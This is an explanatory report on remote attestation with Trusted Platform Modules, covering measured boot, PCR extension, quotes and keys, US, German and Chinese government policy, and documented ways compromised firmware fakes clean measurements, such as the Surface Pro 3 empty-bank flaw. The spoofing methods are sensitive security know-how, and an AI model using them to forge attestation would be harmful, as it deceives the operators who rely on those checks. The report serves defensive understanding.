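# Remote attestation with Trusted Platform Modules in government computing

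## How does a TPM produce evidence that a distant party can check?

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security component in a computer, either a separate chip or a function inside the main processor. It protects cryptographic keys and signs records of the software the computer loaded at startup. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the specification, the *TPM 2.0 Library*, and last revised it in March 2026. TPMs are in desktops, laptops and servers across most enterprise networks, and the US Defense Department has since 2014 directed its component organizations to buy computers with them, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance sheet *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024).

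Remote attestation means using those signed records to show somebody elsewhere which machine they are dealing with and what software it loaded. A computer under an attacker's control can report whatever the attacker likes about its health. Network engineers call this old difficulty the lying endpoint problem. A TPM addresses it by keeping part of the record where the computer's own software can't rewrite it. People who want to verify how AI chips are used have proposed much the same technique for that hardware.

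Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay describe the whole procedure step by step in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. They work at Juniper, Cisco and the NSA. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, published the document in December 2024. The procedure is meant for routers and switches, but the core mechanism is the same in a PC.

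### From power-on to a register value

When the machine starts, the processor runs a small piece of firmware, the low-level code that the manufacturer installs on the board. This firmware measures the code that runs next by computing its cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 reads a file of any length and returns a 32-byte number, and changing a single bit of the file gives an entirely different number. The firmware sends the hash to the TPM, adds an entry to a log in ordinary memory, and only then starts the code it measured.

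The newly started code then does the same for the next piece of code. On a typical server, the firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. Engineers call this startup process measured boot. A Linux kernel can then use its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) to measure individual files as programs open them.

Inside the TPM, the hashes go into Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). A TPM has between eight and twenty-four of these, each big enough to hold one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only *extend* the register, and Google's *TPM Carte Blanche*, a security advisory about a vulnerability from 2021, gives the rule in one line:

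`PCR_new = Hash(PCR_old || Hash(data))`

The double bar means joining two strings of bytes end to end. The TPM appends the new measurement to the register's old contents, hashes the combined string and stores the result back in the register. The registers that record the boot return to their starting value, normally all zeros, only when the machine resets.

By convention, most PCRs come in pairs, with the even-numbered register for code and the odd-numbered one for its configuration. PCRs 0 and 1 cover the boot firmware and its settings, 2 and 3 cover add-in cards, and 4 and 5 cover the program that loads the operating system. This separation lets an administrator update one class of software without changing the values for the rest. A single register may still combine dozens or thousands of measurements.

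### A worked example

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so take a toy version in which every hash is a two-digit number. To extend the register, write its old value and the new measurement side by side as a four-digit number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Three components load: a firmware driver with hash 41, a bootloader with hash 17 and a kernel with hash 68. All of them go into one PCR, which starts at 00. (A real PC would spread them over several.)

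| | Intended boot | Bootloader and kernel measured in the other order | Modified bootloader, hash 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first measurement | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| After the second | 4117 → 43 | 4168 → 94 | 4152 → 78 |
| After the third | 4368 → 03 | 9417 → 08 | 7868 → 11 |

The intended boot leaves the PCR at 03. Measuring the same files in a different order gives 08, because each result feeds into the next step. If only the bootloader is modified, the PCR ends at 11, even though the kernel that loaded last was genuine. The modified bootloader cannot undo its own measurement, because the firmware extended the PCR before the bootloader ran.

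An attacker can defeat the toy hash. If the register is at 11, extending it once more with the value 67 returns it to the healthy value, because dividing 1167 by 97 leaves 3. With two digits, anyone can find 67 by trial and error. With SHA-256, the same search would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make, and the whole scheme depends on that.

Attestation also depends on nobody being able to build two different files with the same hash. Researchers have built such files for SHA-1, the only hash that the older TPM 1.2 offers, which is why Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0. An attacker who can make a malicious file match the hash of a good one gets past attestation.

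### Why the log needs no protection

A final value of 11 shows that something differed from the intended boot, but not what. The event log provides that detail. Each entry holds one measurement and some readable text about its source (for example, "BIOS measured the Windows OS loader"). The log is unsigned, and malware on the machine can rewrite it.

Whoever receives the log can detect changes by replaying it. They start from zero, apply the extend rule to each entry in order, and compare the result with the value in the TPM. If the attacker with the modified bootloader edits the log to read 41, 17, 68, the replay gives 03 but the TPM reports 11, which exposes the edit. Replaying the log also exposes deleted or reordered entries. An attacker can destroy the log, but then the machine has no log to present when someone checks it.

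The TPM accepts measurements from any program without checking the sender. Keylime's *Attestation Security* (Keylime is open-source software for checking attestations) explains that a program can therefore append a false entry to the log and extend the PCR to match, and replay won't detect it. An attacker gains little from this in a boot log, because boot events recorded after the boot has ended make no sense. In an IMA log, the false entries look just like real ones, though the attacker still can't remove earlier true entries.

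### The quote and the verdict

To get evidence from a machine, a verifier (the party or service that checks attestation evidence) sends the machine a fresh random number, called a nonce, and a list of the PCRs it needs. The TPM puts the current PCR values and the nonce into one structure and signs it with a private key that never leaves the TPM. The result is called a quote. The machine's ordinary software sends the quote and the event log back to the verifier. Even if that software is compromised, it can't alter the quote without invalidating the signature.

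Fedorkow and colleagues then list the checks. If any of them fails, the verifier should not trust the device.

1. The signature on the quote has to be valid.
2. The nonce has to be the one the verifier just sent. Otherwise the machine may be replaying an old quote from before an infection.
3. Replaying the log has to reproduce the signed PCR values.
4. The log entries that the verifier considers important have to match reference values, which are known-good measurements. These usually come from the manufacturer, in a signed list called a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM).
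5. The log entries as a set have to satisfy the verifier's policy.
6. The quote has to arrive soon enough after the request to count as fresh.

The verifier can skip the log if it already knows that the PCR value is good. This works for early firmware, which runs in a fixed order and so produces one correct value for each version. It tends not to work once an operating system is running many programs at once, because the order of events varies between boots, which changes the PCR value. The verifier then has to check each log entry.

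Some of this depends on local judgement, which a manufacturer's list cannot replace. For example, one administrator will treat a boot from a removable drive as a security violation, while another will treat it as an authorised recovery procedure.

The verdict also mostly reflects the system's state at startup. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* that evidence recorded only at boot misses later attacks, and a server may run for a long time between reboots. IMA narrows the gap by measuring files when programs use them, but malicious changes to a running kernel's memory do not appear in the boot measurements.

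### Two keys and a challenge

A valid signature is worth little until the verifier can tie the signing key to a real TPM. That takes two keys.

The endorsement key (EK) is the TPM's built-in identity key, and the manufacturer usually loads a certificate for it into the TPM. The EK can decrypt and, according to the NSA, can serve much like a serial number, but it can't sign messages or perform attestation. The attestation key (AK) signs quotes. The NSA calls the AK an identity key, and Microsoft's services call it an AIK.

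The AK is a *restricted* signing key, which means the TPM uses it to sign quotes that the TPM itself has assembled, but will not sign a fake quote supplied by a program. If the AK were an ordinary signing key, malware could write a false quote that made the machine look uncompromised and have the TPM sign it.

On most PCs, the owner or the operating system creates the AK after the machine leaves the factory. The new AK has no certificate, so someone has to establish that it is in the same TPM as the certified EK. Because the EK can't sign a statement confirming this, the check relies on a credential challenge, which Google traced in Microsoft's certificate service by watching the network traffic.

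The machine sends the service its EK certificate and the public half of the new AK. The service generates a secret, encrypts it so that only the holder of that EK can decrypt it, and specifies the AK that the TPM must check for. The TPM decrypts the message and releases the secret only if it holds that AK. Receiving the correct secret confirms that one TPM holds both keys, so the service issues a certificate for the AK. Verifiers can then check quotes against the AK's certificate without using the EK.

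All this ties the AK to a TPM, but it doesn't tie the TPM to a particular computer. The EK certificate doesn't identify the device that contains the TPM, which according to Keylime was a deliberate choice by the Trusted Computing Group. Unless the verifier has another way to link the TPM to the computer, a compromised machine can forward a healthy machine's quote and present it as its own.

For network equipment, Fedorkow and colleagues address this by requiring the manufacturer to install an identity key and an AK at the factory, with certificates that carry the same serial number. The verifier uses the identity key to confirm which device it is connected to, then checks that the quote comes from a device with the same serial number. Other owners keep their own inventory of which key belongs to which machine. Issuing and maintaining the certificates takes considerable work.

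### Who checks, and who acts on the result

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues in January 2023, sets out the IETF's general model of attestation and names the parties. The attester is the device that produces evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result. The relying party acts on that result, for instance by letting the device onto a network or sending it health records. An endorser vouches for the device's ability to produce sound evidence, and a reference value provider supplies the known-good measurements. For a laptop or a router, the manufacturer commonly fills the last two roles.

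The verifier's result can reach a relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and shows it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the device sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and gets the result back. One machine can also act as both verifier and relying party.

Either way, the relying party doesn't need to understand PCRs or event logs, which makes attestation much easier to use. But the relying party has to trust whoever runs the verifier as well as whoever built the device.

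### Sealing and Secure Boot

PCR values can also protect secrets without a verifier, through sealing. Sealing encrypts a secret so that the TPM releases it only under set conditions, such as given PCR values. A common example is BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. By default, the TPM releases BitLocker's key only if the measurements of the firmware, the boot loader and several other items match the expected state. If a thief moves the disk to another computer or tampers with the boot loader, the key stays locked. A legitimate firmware update can also change the measurements, so updates need some care.

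The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) calls this sort of arrangement implicit attestation. If a machine uses a key that is available only to the right device in the right state, others can infer that it is that device in that state without looking at a log. The inference is only as good as the conditions set on the key's use, though, and a refusal doesn't show what went wrong.

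Measured boot records what runs during startup but does not block any of it. A machine with a malicious bootloader will measure it, record the hash and run it, and the damage will be discovered only if somebody reads the record. The NSA describes the TPM as "an observer by design". Secure Boot, a separate firmware feature, checks signatures during startup and refuses to run code that lacks an approved one, but it gives an outside party no way to verify what happened.

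Secure Boot can also accept old bootloaders with known vulnerabilities, because their signatures are still valid, and attackers have broken into systems by reinstalling them. The problem has been hard to fix because revoking the signing key would stop many machines from booting. Measured boot records the bootloader's exact hash, so Keylime recommends that verifiers check this hash against a list of current versions rather than rely on Secure Boot alone.

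Secure Boot and the TPM work well together. The TPM's PCR 7 records Secure Boot's keys and policy, so a verifier can see which rules were in force. When the NSA compared the two in 2024, Secure Boot had widely available, quickly updated lists of trusted and revoked signatures, while the TPM had nothing equivalent for its measurements.

### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

Everything above applies to a TPM in any form, but the form affects how much a quote is worth. A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, from a maker such as Infineon, Nuvoton or STMicroelectronics, and it talks to the rest of the machine over a simple set of wires. A firmware TPM runs inside a larger package such as the main processor, and AMD and Intel both make them. (The NSA prefers the name "integrated TPM", because discrete chips have firmware as well.)

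The NSA does not favor either discrete or firmware TPMs. Discrete chips often have stronger security certification and better protection against tampering, but someone with physical access can eavesdrop by probing the wires. Firmware TPMs are much harder to eavesdrop on, but they may have weaker certification. They also share a chip with other code, which exposes them to side-channel attacks, where an attacker infers secrets from things like timing.

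A virtual TPM is software that imitates a TPM, usually for a virtual machine in a cloud. Some virtual TPMs use a physical TPM in the host, and the Defense Department accepts those under its purchasing rule, but not ones with no link to hardware. A customer checking a quote from a virtual TPM is mostly trusting the cloud provider. According to Keylime, virtual TPMs have no certification programme, so the customer typically has only the provider's word that they follow the specification.

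### What a valid quote takes for granted

Suppose that every check passes. The verdict still depends on four things that the quote can't establish.

The first code the computer runs has to be trustworthy. Nothing measures it before it runs, so an attacker who controls it can send the TPM the hash of good firmware while starting something else, and every later value will look right. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) states that all later evidence is suspect if this code isn't trustworthy. The TPM's maker can't guarantee that it is, so the computer's manufacturer has to protect the code by making it unchangeable, requiring signed updates or checking it with separate hardware. These protections have failed on real machines. There must also be no way to reset the PCRs without running the first code again, or an attacker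 could clear the record and replace it with one that looks good.

The TPM has to be genuine, with private keys that have never left it. The EK certificate is evidence of this, provided the manufacturer's signing keys and factory are sound. Anyone with a copy of the AK could sign quotes for a machine that doesn't exist.

The path between the processor and the TPM has to be free of tampering. With a discrete TPM, the measurements cross the motherboard as electrical signals, and someone with physical access to the machine may be able to interfere with them. Fedorkow and colleagues also warn that if someone steals a TPM with an authentic identity and puts it in a counterfeit device, a verifier may be unable to tell the counterfeit from the original. Their remedy is for the owner to protect the equipment physically, which is reasonable when the owner wants the evidence but doesn't help a verifier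 who suspects the owner.

The reference values have to be correct. A signed manifest shows who supplied them, but an insider may have slipped malicious code into the software before anyone computed the hashes. Somebody also has to supply the values, and the NSA found in 2024 that few vendors did. Even a perfect match shows only that the machine loaded a known package, so the owner still has to decide whether it was the right one for the job.

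More cryptography can replace some of these assumptions with others. For instance, another piece of hardware can attest to the first code that runs, but someone must then vouch for that hardware. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft for public review, says that part of a system's trustworthiness always comes from outside the automated process, through design reviews, audits of manufacturing and physical security.

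## What have governments required, and what did they get?

In about 2005, the NSA began promoting trusted computing, the industry's name for TPMs and the technologies built around them. Its High Assurance Platform programme aimed to build secure workstations and network equipment from ordinary commercial products. According to the NSA's *Using Trusted Computing Technologies to Provide Security in a Connected World*, the programme showed that this was possible, and companies later sold products based on the work.

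The armed services started buying the chips soon afterwards. Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported that the Army would shortly require a TPM in every computer, to work with security features in Windows Vista, which Microsoft had not yet released. The Army had already bought Dell and Gateway laptops with TPMs that March.

### A rule about future software

The Defense Department's chief information officer issued its TPM rule on 3 July 2007, although people usually date it to 2014, as the NSA does. The rule appears in the department's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007). This memo is mostly about encrypting laptops and thumb drives, because government and industry had lost many that held personal data. One paragraph requires all new servers, desktops, laptops and handheld computers to include a TPM, version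 1.2 or higher, where the technology is available. Anyone who bought a machine without one had to justify it in writing.

The memo included the TPM paragraph in "anticipation of emerging encryption product capabilities" and because devices would need to be authenticated in the future. The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) explained the following March that many future software products would use the TPM and that several parts of the department wanted to be ready for them. Most new computers came with a TPM anyway, and the department did not ask anyone to retrofit old ones.

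According to the same answers, the Department of Defense required the chip but at first told its staff not to use BitLocker, one of the main products that used it, for the data that the memo was meant to protect. It did so because BitLocker had not yet passed the federal validation for cryptographic products.

Buying early was still a reasonable bet, because adding a TPM to a machine already in service is awkward and one that comes as standard costs little. But the rule set no deadline for using the chips and did not define what would count as using them.

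### The NSA's plan for checking machines

The NSA did have a use in mind, which it described in a brochure from April 2010. Its research arm was developing a system called Host Integrity at Startup. Every time a user logged in, the computer would send its boot measurements to a central server, which would compare them with that machine's previous ones. If they had changed, the server could email an administrator. A change just after a software patch suggested that the patch had installed properly, while a change without a patch might mean malware or software that the user shouldn't have installed.

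This design compares each machine with its own history, so it doesn't need a list of good measurements from the manufacturer. That avoids one of the harder parts of attestation, but the server can't detect a machine that was already compromised when it sent its first report, and someone has to find out the reason for each change.

The NSA expected to extend the measurements to virus scanners, email clients and web browsers, and eventually to let only compliant machines onto operational networks. It told network owners they could get basic information about their machines "without expensive hardware or excessive administrative overhead".

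Interest was high at first. The NSA (2010) counted nearly 500 people at its first Trusted Computing Conference in September 2010. *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs* (Wilson, 2011) describes a different mood at the second conference a year later. When a speaker asked everyone who thought the technology was ready to deploy to stand up, no one did, even though the room was full of people who worked on trusted computing or advocated it.

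Neil Kittleson, who managed the NSA's trusted computing portfolio, told the conference that the High Assurance Platform "hasn't gotten the traction it needed" and admitted to "a bit of fatigue" after six years. Kittleson said there were so few deployments that hardly any organisation could vouch for the cost. Steven Sprague, who ran the TPM software company Wave Systems, put the extra cost of a PC set up for trusted computing at about $300. Sprague also complained that most vendors gave poor instructions. For instance, there was no technical guide to using a TPM to log in to a Cisco or Juniper switch, so Wave was writing its own. Sprague, who had products to sell, had no obvious reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

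### The clause in Instruction 8500.01

On 14 March 2014, the Department of Defense replaced the 2007 memo with Instruction 8500.01, *Cybersecurity* (2014). One paragraph in the instruction's general considerations for information technology requires new computers of every kind, from servers to mobile phones, to have a TPM of version 1.2 or higher "where required by DISA STIGs" and if one is available. DISA is the Defense Information Systems Agency, and its Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs) are the department's configuration rules for particular products, such as a version of Windows.

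The 2014 instruction is worded much like the 2007 memo. The memo anticipated encryption and device authentication, and the instruction adds measurement and device integrity, which are what attestation is for. However, the instruction applies only where a STIG calls for a TPM, while the memo applied to all new computers.

The instruction also requires the TPM to conform to the Trusted Computing Group's standards and the vendor to deliver the machine with the TPM turned on and ready to set up. As before, a buyer who goes without an available TPM must justify it in writing. The Department of Defense also directed the NSA's director to identify use cases, standards and plans for using TPMs fully, including to verify firmware and operating systems. The instruction's paragraph on TPMs does not require anyone to request or check a TPM quote.

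The department amended the instruction on 7 October 2019. It described the changes as administrative, and its summary of them doesn't mention TPMs. So the rule still accepts version 1.2, whose only hash algorithm, SHA-1, is broken, although the NSA now recommends version 2.0 or later.

The department has not reissued the instruction since. In early September 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of what is now the Department of War, still gave the 2014 date and the 2019 change. A revision may be coming, since *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), a slide presentation from December 2025, showed that the department was reviewing all its cybersecurity directives and instructions to update them. Resnick heads the department's work on "zero trust", an approach in which a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting whatever is already inside.

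### What the NSA's 2024 sheet requires and recommends

The NSA published its list of use cases in November 2024, more than ten years after the department asked for one. In the announcement, NSA analyst Zachary Blum described these as uses "that have long been undefined" (NSA, 2024). The list separates uses that the STIGs already require from those the NSA only recommends and those that depend on products that don't exist yet.

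| Use of the TPM | Status in November 2024 | Does anyone outside the machine check its boot evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting login credentials | Required by STIGs on centrally managed devices | No |
| Protecting stored data | STIGs require the protection on many devices, and a TPM is one way to provide it | No |
| Identifying devices for an inventory | Recommended | No |
| Checking that hardware arrived as ordered | Recommended | Not necessarily; the buyer compares the device with factory records |
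| Watching for changes in boot measurements | Recommended | Yes, an administrator or a monitoring product |
| Checking integrity continuously and controlling network access | Future | Yes, automatically |

The credential rule applies to devices that join a central account system, such as a Windows domain. Windows provides Credential Guard for this, and Red Hat Linux provides a key storage service in its kernel. Administrators have to set up either one to protect its keys with the TPM, so that someone who copies the credentials to another machine can't use them. Tying the keys to a particular boot state is optional, according to the NSA.

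The STIGs require stored data to be protected but leave the method open. An organisation can encrypt its disks without using the TPM, and the NSA mentions self-encrypting drives as a common alternative. BitLocker checks the boot measurements locally, so a central office learns nothing from the check.

Neither of the required uses involves remote attestation. The closest recommended use is monitoring boot measurements for changes, a capability the NSA was already building in 2010. The NSA thinks boot measurements suit this well because they cover a limited set of components and should change rarely and at predictable times. Several commercial products can read them. Some only report unexpected changes, while others assess whether a machine is trustworthy.

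According to the sheet, an organisation that buys devices with TPMs satisfies Instruction 8500.01 even if it doesn't use the TPMs. The NSA writes that the department "only requires organizations to purchase devices that include TPMs", where the STIGs call for them. The NSA strongly recommends using the TPMs as well, and the STIGs impose their own duties, such as the credential rule.

The NSA leaves many of the uses optional because it believes that some could make devices unavailable to an unacceptable degree for some missions. It gives no example, but a firmware update could change a laptop's boot measurements before the list of approved values is updated, so that the network blocks the laptop. In an office, somebody might lose a morning's work, but on a ship or at a forward base the result could be worse than the attack that the check was supposed to prevent. The NSA expects to require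 more of the recommended uses as the supporting products mature.

I would not read the sheet as evidence that the department tried attestation at scale and found that it failed.

 The department never required its organisations to try.

### Which virtual TPMs count

Discrete TPMs, firmware TPMs, and virtual TPMs that rely on the host's physical TPM all satisfy the instruction. The NSA rejects virtual TPMs with no link to a physical TPM or other hardware security technology.

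Some cloud providers run virtual TPMs that rely on another hardware protection instead of a physical TPM, such as a secure enclave, which isolates code and data inside the processor. The NSA groups these with the software-only designs in one sentence, but its final wording excludes only designs with no hardware link of any sort, so a buyer could reasonably read the text as either allowing or excluding them.

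### Germany and control by the owner

German officials spent more time on who would control an agency's computers than on what a TPM could do for the agency. In August 2002, the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, set up a 17-member project group to examine TPMs and Palladium, a security system Microsoft was planning for Windows.

In *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2003), the German government told members of parliament that the federal administration would use Palladium only if it had complete control over all the security mechanisms and interfaces, and that it would have to verify the software involved. The government saw the appeal of an operating system that malware couldn't alter, but it worried that an outside body might one day dictate what people could do with their documents, which would allow very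 extensive censorship. It also feared that certification could hold back open-source software and make it harder for small companies to enter the market.

The members of parliament also asked whether a few mostly foreign companies could gain significant control over German systems and data. The government replied that it had no factual grounds for this fear at the time. However, it noted that US companies dominated the consortium behind the TPM and that few German companies belonged to it, and it promised to keep watching.

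The German interior ministry made the demand for control more specific in a white paper in November 2012. Owners must have complete control of the trusted computing systems in their devices, as quoted by FSFE (2012), a European free software group that had campaigned for this. They could hand control to somebody else only through conscious and informed consent. *German government issues white paper on secure boot* (mkerrisk, 2012) reports that the ministry also wanted manufacturers to deliver devices with these systems switched off, and to let owners who had switched them on switch them off again. The US instruction, issued sixteen months later, required them to be on by default.

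The dispute became public in August 2013, during the revelations about US surveillance. The German newspaper site Zeit Online had obtained internal government documents describing this form of trusted computing as unacceptable for the federal administration and for critical infrastructure. In response, the BSI said that using Windows 8 with a TPM 2.0 meant "a loss of control over the operating system and the hardware used", according to Redmondmag's *German Agency Sees Security Issues with Windows 8 and TPM 2.0* (2013). The BSI suggested that third parties could exploit this for sabotage. Rüdiger Weis, an academic in Berlin, called the chip a dream for the NSA.

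News coverage made the BSI's position sound stronger than it was. The BSI stated that it was not warning the public, companies or the federal administration against Windows 8, in a passage that Volker (2013) quoted on a free software mailing list. It did see critical aspects in certain situations where Windows 8 ran on hardware with a TPM 2.0. According to NDTV's *Windows 8 PCs vulnerable to cyber threats warns German agency*, the BSI did not specify how the loss of control could come about. The episode is good evidence that German officials were uneasy, but it does little to show that the TPM had a flaw.

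Microsoft told Redmondmag that the fears about control were mistaken, because manufacturers could supply ordinary PCs with the TPM turned off, and users could clear the TPM and give it to another operating system. Microsoft defended leaving the TPM on by default, saying that most people never change a default and would be less secure if they had to turn it on themselves.

Later work by the BSI supports part of each side's case. In its *SiSyPHuS Win10* studies of Windows 10, researchers used Linux to set a TPM's owner password and take ownership of the chip. This showed that the owner could take control away from Windows. But Windows then treated the TPM as untrustworthy, and the Windows settings gave the user no way to enter the password and carry out protected commands. An owner therefore could not both hold the password and have Windows make full use of the TPM.

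Owner control and attestation need not conflict inside a government office, where the agency owns the machines, runs the verifier and wants to catch outsiders who tamper with them. They conflict when someone other than the owner wants evidence that the owner can't fake, because that evidence is reliable only if the owner gives up some control over the machine. German officials objected to this arrangement years before attestation was common.

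### China's alternative

China went further than Germany and specified its own chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module. It does much the same job as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms: SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. This removes the dependence on foreign cryptography at the root of the system, but users still have to trust the manufacturer. A foreign verifier would have as much reason to distrust a Chinese chip as a Chinese verifier would have to distrust a foreign one.

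China's national standard for protecting information systems, GB/T 22239-2019, also covers the chips' function, "trusted verification", at four grades of system. At the lowest grade, a device uses a root of trust to check its boot and system programs, and raises an alarm if the check fails. At the second grade, it also checks configuration settings and applications, and sends the results to a central security office. The third grade adds checks at key points while applications run, and the fourth adds them at every stage of execution.

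On paper, the Chinese standard goes well beyond the US instruction, which doesn't call for measurements to be sent anywhere. But the standard says operators *may* carry out trusted verification, while for most other controls it says they *shall*. So both governments have described checks without making them compulsory.

### Three numbers that people confuse

The large numbers reported for TPMs are nearly always counts of machines that contain one, so they do not show that remote attestation works at scale. Far fewer machines may use the TPM for disk encryption, and fewer still may send quotes to a verifier that checks them.

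Wilson put the number of PCs with a TPM at more than 500 million in 2011. The Trusted Computing Group (2010) had estimated 350 million for 2010, rising to about 684 million in 2013. Its figures grow by exactly 25% every year, so the later ones are projections. The total must be much higher today, since Windows 11 requires a TPM 2.0. Microsoft has put the number of active Windows devices at about 1.4 billion, but that includes older machines that may not have a TPM. Neither the instruction nor the NSA's sheet gives a number for the Defense Department.

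It's also unclear how many of these machines have a TPM because of government rules. The Department of Defense acknowledged in 2008 that most new computers already had one, and the NSA wrote in 2010 that it was hard to buy a PC without one. The department may have encouraged manufacturers to keep including the chips, but it largely required what they were already selling.

**Machines that use the TPM for disk encryption.** There appears to be no reliable worldwide total, but there are figures for single deployments. Sprague told the 2011 conference that the chemical company BASF was using TPMs for encryption on about 80,000 devices. That figure comes from a vendor describing a customer.

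Figures for encrypted machines don't show how many used a TPM. After the 2007 memo, the Department of Defense had its components report when they had encrypted 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their mobile devices. Those percentages covered devices encrypted with any approved product, and BitLocker wasn't approved at the time, so a component could have reached 100% without using any TPMs.

There appears to be no published count, for the Defense Department or for the world, of the machines whose quotes a verifier checks. That count would show how widely organisations use remote attestation, and indirect evidence suggests that it was small. In 2011, Wilson found that most enterprises hadn't turned their TPMs on. Sprague mentioned an 85,000-seat deployment of trusted computing at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, but such a deployment can mean logins or encryption with no verifier involved.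 In 2024, the NSA still knew of no finished product that combined TPM identities, quotes and known-good measurements to decide which machines to admit to a network.

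## Do the boot measurements describe what actually ran?

An organisation that checks quotes still has to trust the code that took the measurements. The TPM doesn't read the computer's memory or disk, so it can't check whether a hash belongs to the program that ran. A genuine TPM with a certified key can therefore sign a false record of a boot.

Firmware under an attacker's control can send the TPM the hashes of good code while starting something else. Firmware that sends no hashes is just as useful to an attacker. In the earlier toy example, the register would still be at 00 when the attacker's operating system started, and that system could send 41, 17 and 68 itself to reach the healthy value of 03. In both cases, the signature is valid, the nonce is fresh and the log replays correctly.

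Engineers call the first code that takes measurements the root of trust for measurement. On a PC it is usually part of the boot firmware, on a flash chip that the manufacturer can update. Any entry about it in PCR 0 is a value that it supplied about itself. (An attacker with the machine in hand can also tamper with the wires to the TPM, but none of the attacks below needs that.)

### Altered firmware with clean measurements

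In 2013, researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, demonstrated the problem on a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop. The laptop's root of trust for measurement was part of its BIOS, or boot firmware. *BIOS Chronomancy*, by Butterworth, Kallenberg, Kovah and colleagues, reports that after they changed 51 bytes of the BIOS, it still sent the TPM the same values as the unmodified BIOS.

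The attacker had to be able to rewrite the BIOS, but did not need to open the laptop. This was possible if the laptop was configured to accept unsigned BIOS updates. Where the laptop required signed updates, the researchers found a flaw that let them install an altered BIOS anyway. Reinstalling a clean BIOS did not reliably remove the infection, because the infected version controlled the update and could copy itself into the new one.

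Their remedy is to time the BIOS as it computes a checksum over its own code. The verifier sends the machine a random number to use in the computation, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The checksum routine is so tightly written that an altered BIOS can produce the right answer only by doing extra work on every pass, such as redirecting each read to a clean copy of the original code. Over many passes, the extra work adds up to a delay the verifier can detect.

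The method doesn't need a trustworthy first piece of code, because a late answer can expose even an attacker who controls the whole BIOS. But the verifier has to know the correct response time for each hardware model, and has to assume that nobody will find a quicker way to fake the answer or get a faster computer to work it out. Manufacturers have mostly tried to make the first code harder to replace instead. On many newer PCs, the processor checks a signature on the first block of firmware before running it.

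### A set of registers left empty

A TPM 2.0 can keep several sets of PCRs, called banks, one for each hash algorithm. If the SHA-1 and SHA-256 banks are both switched on, the firmware has to send every measurement to both. On Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 tablet, firmware up to version 3.11.2550 sent them only to the SHA-1 bank. Google's *CVE-2021-42299*, the TPM Carte Blanche advisory, shows PCRs 0 to 7 of the SHA-256 bank still at zero after Linux had started.

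To exploit this, an attacker had to boot the tablet into their own operating system, for instance from a USB stick while the owner was out of the room. From there, the attacker could fill the empty registers with the measurements of any healthy Windows boot and request a quote, which the TPM would sign with a legitimate AK.

Microsoft runs a verifier called Device Health Attestation. It reads a machine's log and quote and issues a health certificate that records, for example, whether Secure Boot was on. A company's device management software can act on the result. Google used only public documentation to build a tool that could obtain a false certificate from this service. This worked because the log matched the quote and the quote had a valid signature.

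The obvious fix is for the firmware to extend every active bank. A verifier could also have requested the SHA-1 bank, which still held the true record, or rejected tablets of this model with the affected firmware. These measures are not difficult, and basic tools that print the registers were enough to show the fault. Presumably few people compared the banks between the Surface Pro 3's release in 2014 and the publication of Google's findings in 2021.

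The tablet's regular user could have carried out the same attack to get an unapproved system past an employer's check.

### A flaw from 2008 in the network-boot code

In the newest of these cases, nobody had altered the firmware, and it sent its measurements. EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware, the modern replacement for the BIOS. It includes a driver that lets a machine load its operating system over the network, which companies routinely do when they set up servers in bulk. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found a memory error in this driver, and the companies traced it to April 2008, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

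Google's firmware security team found the flaw, CVE-2026-97631, in May, using a review system built on its Gemini models. An unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September by reading the code, without crash reports or test tools, and also wrote a fix. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, published its advisory on 22 October and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

An attacker needs no password, but has to reach the machine over the network during the short time it is booting that way. The attack can always crash the machine and stop it from booting. To run code, the attacker also has to know which firmware build the machine has. Google's team ran code in the lab and changed the firmware's signature checks, and the machine then booted an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on.

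Google's demonstration targeted Secure Boot, so the effects on the TPM described here are inferred from the order of events in a measured boot. The early measurements remain accurate, because the firmware has already recorded itself by the time the network driver runs, and the attacker can't remove that entry. The entry also matches the manufacturer's reference value, because the flaw was in the manufacturer's own code. PCR 7 would presumably still show, correctly, that Secure Boot was on.

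Any measurement taken after the break-in could be false. If the attacker changes only the signature checks, the firmware may still measure the unsigned operating system, and a verifier will see an unfamiliar hash. But an attacker who can rewrite the signature checks can probably also rewrite the measuring routine, and send the TPM the hashes of an approved bootloader and kernel while starting different software. In the toy example, the first value, 41, would be true and the other two false, but the register would still end at 03.

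New firmware fixes the flaw, but Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines, since each manufacturer has to build it into its own updates. Until then, a server that never boots from the network doesn't expose the driver. A verifier with current reference values can use attestation to find the machines that still need the update, because PCR 0 differs between the old firmware and the new. Attestation couldn't have found them before May, when neither company knew about the flaw.

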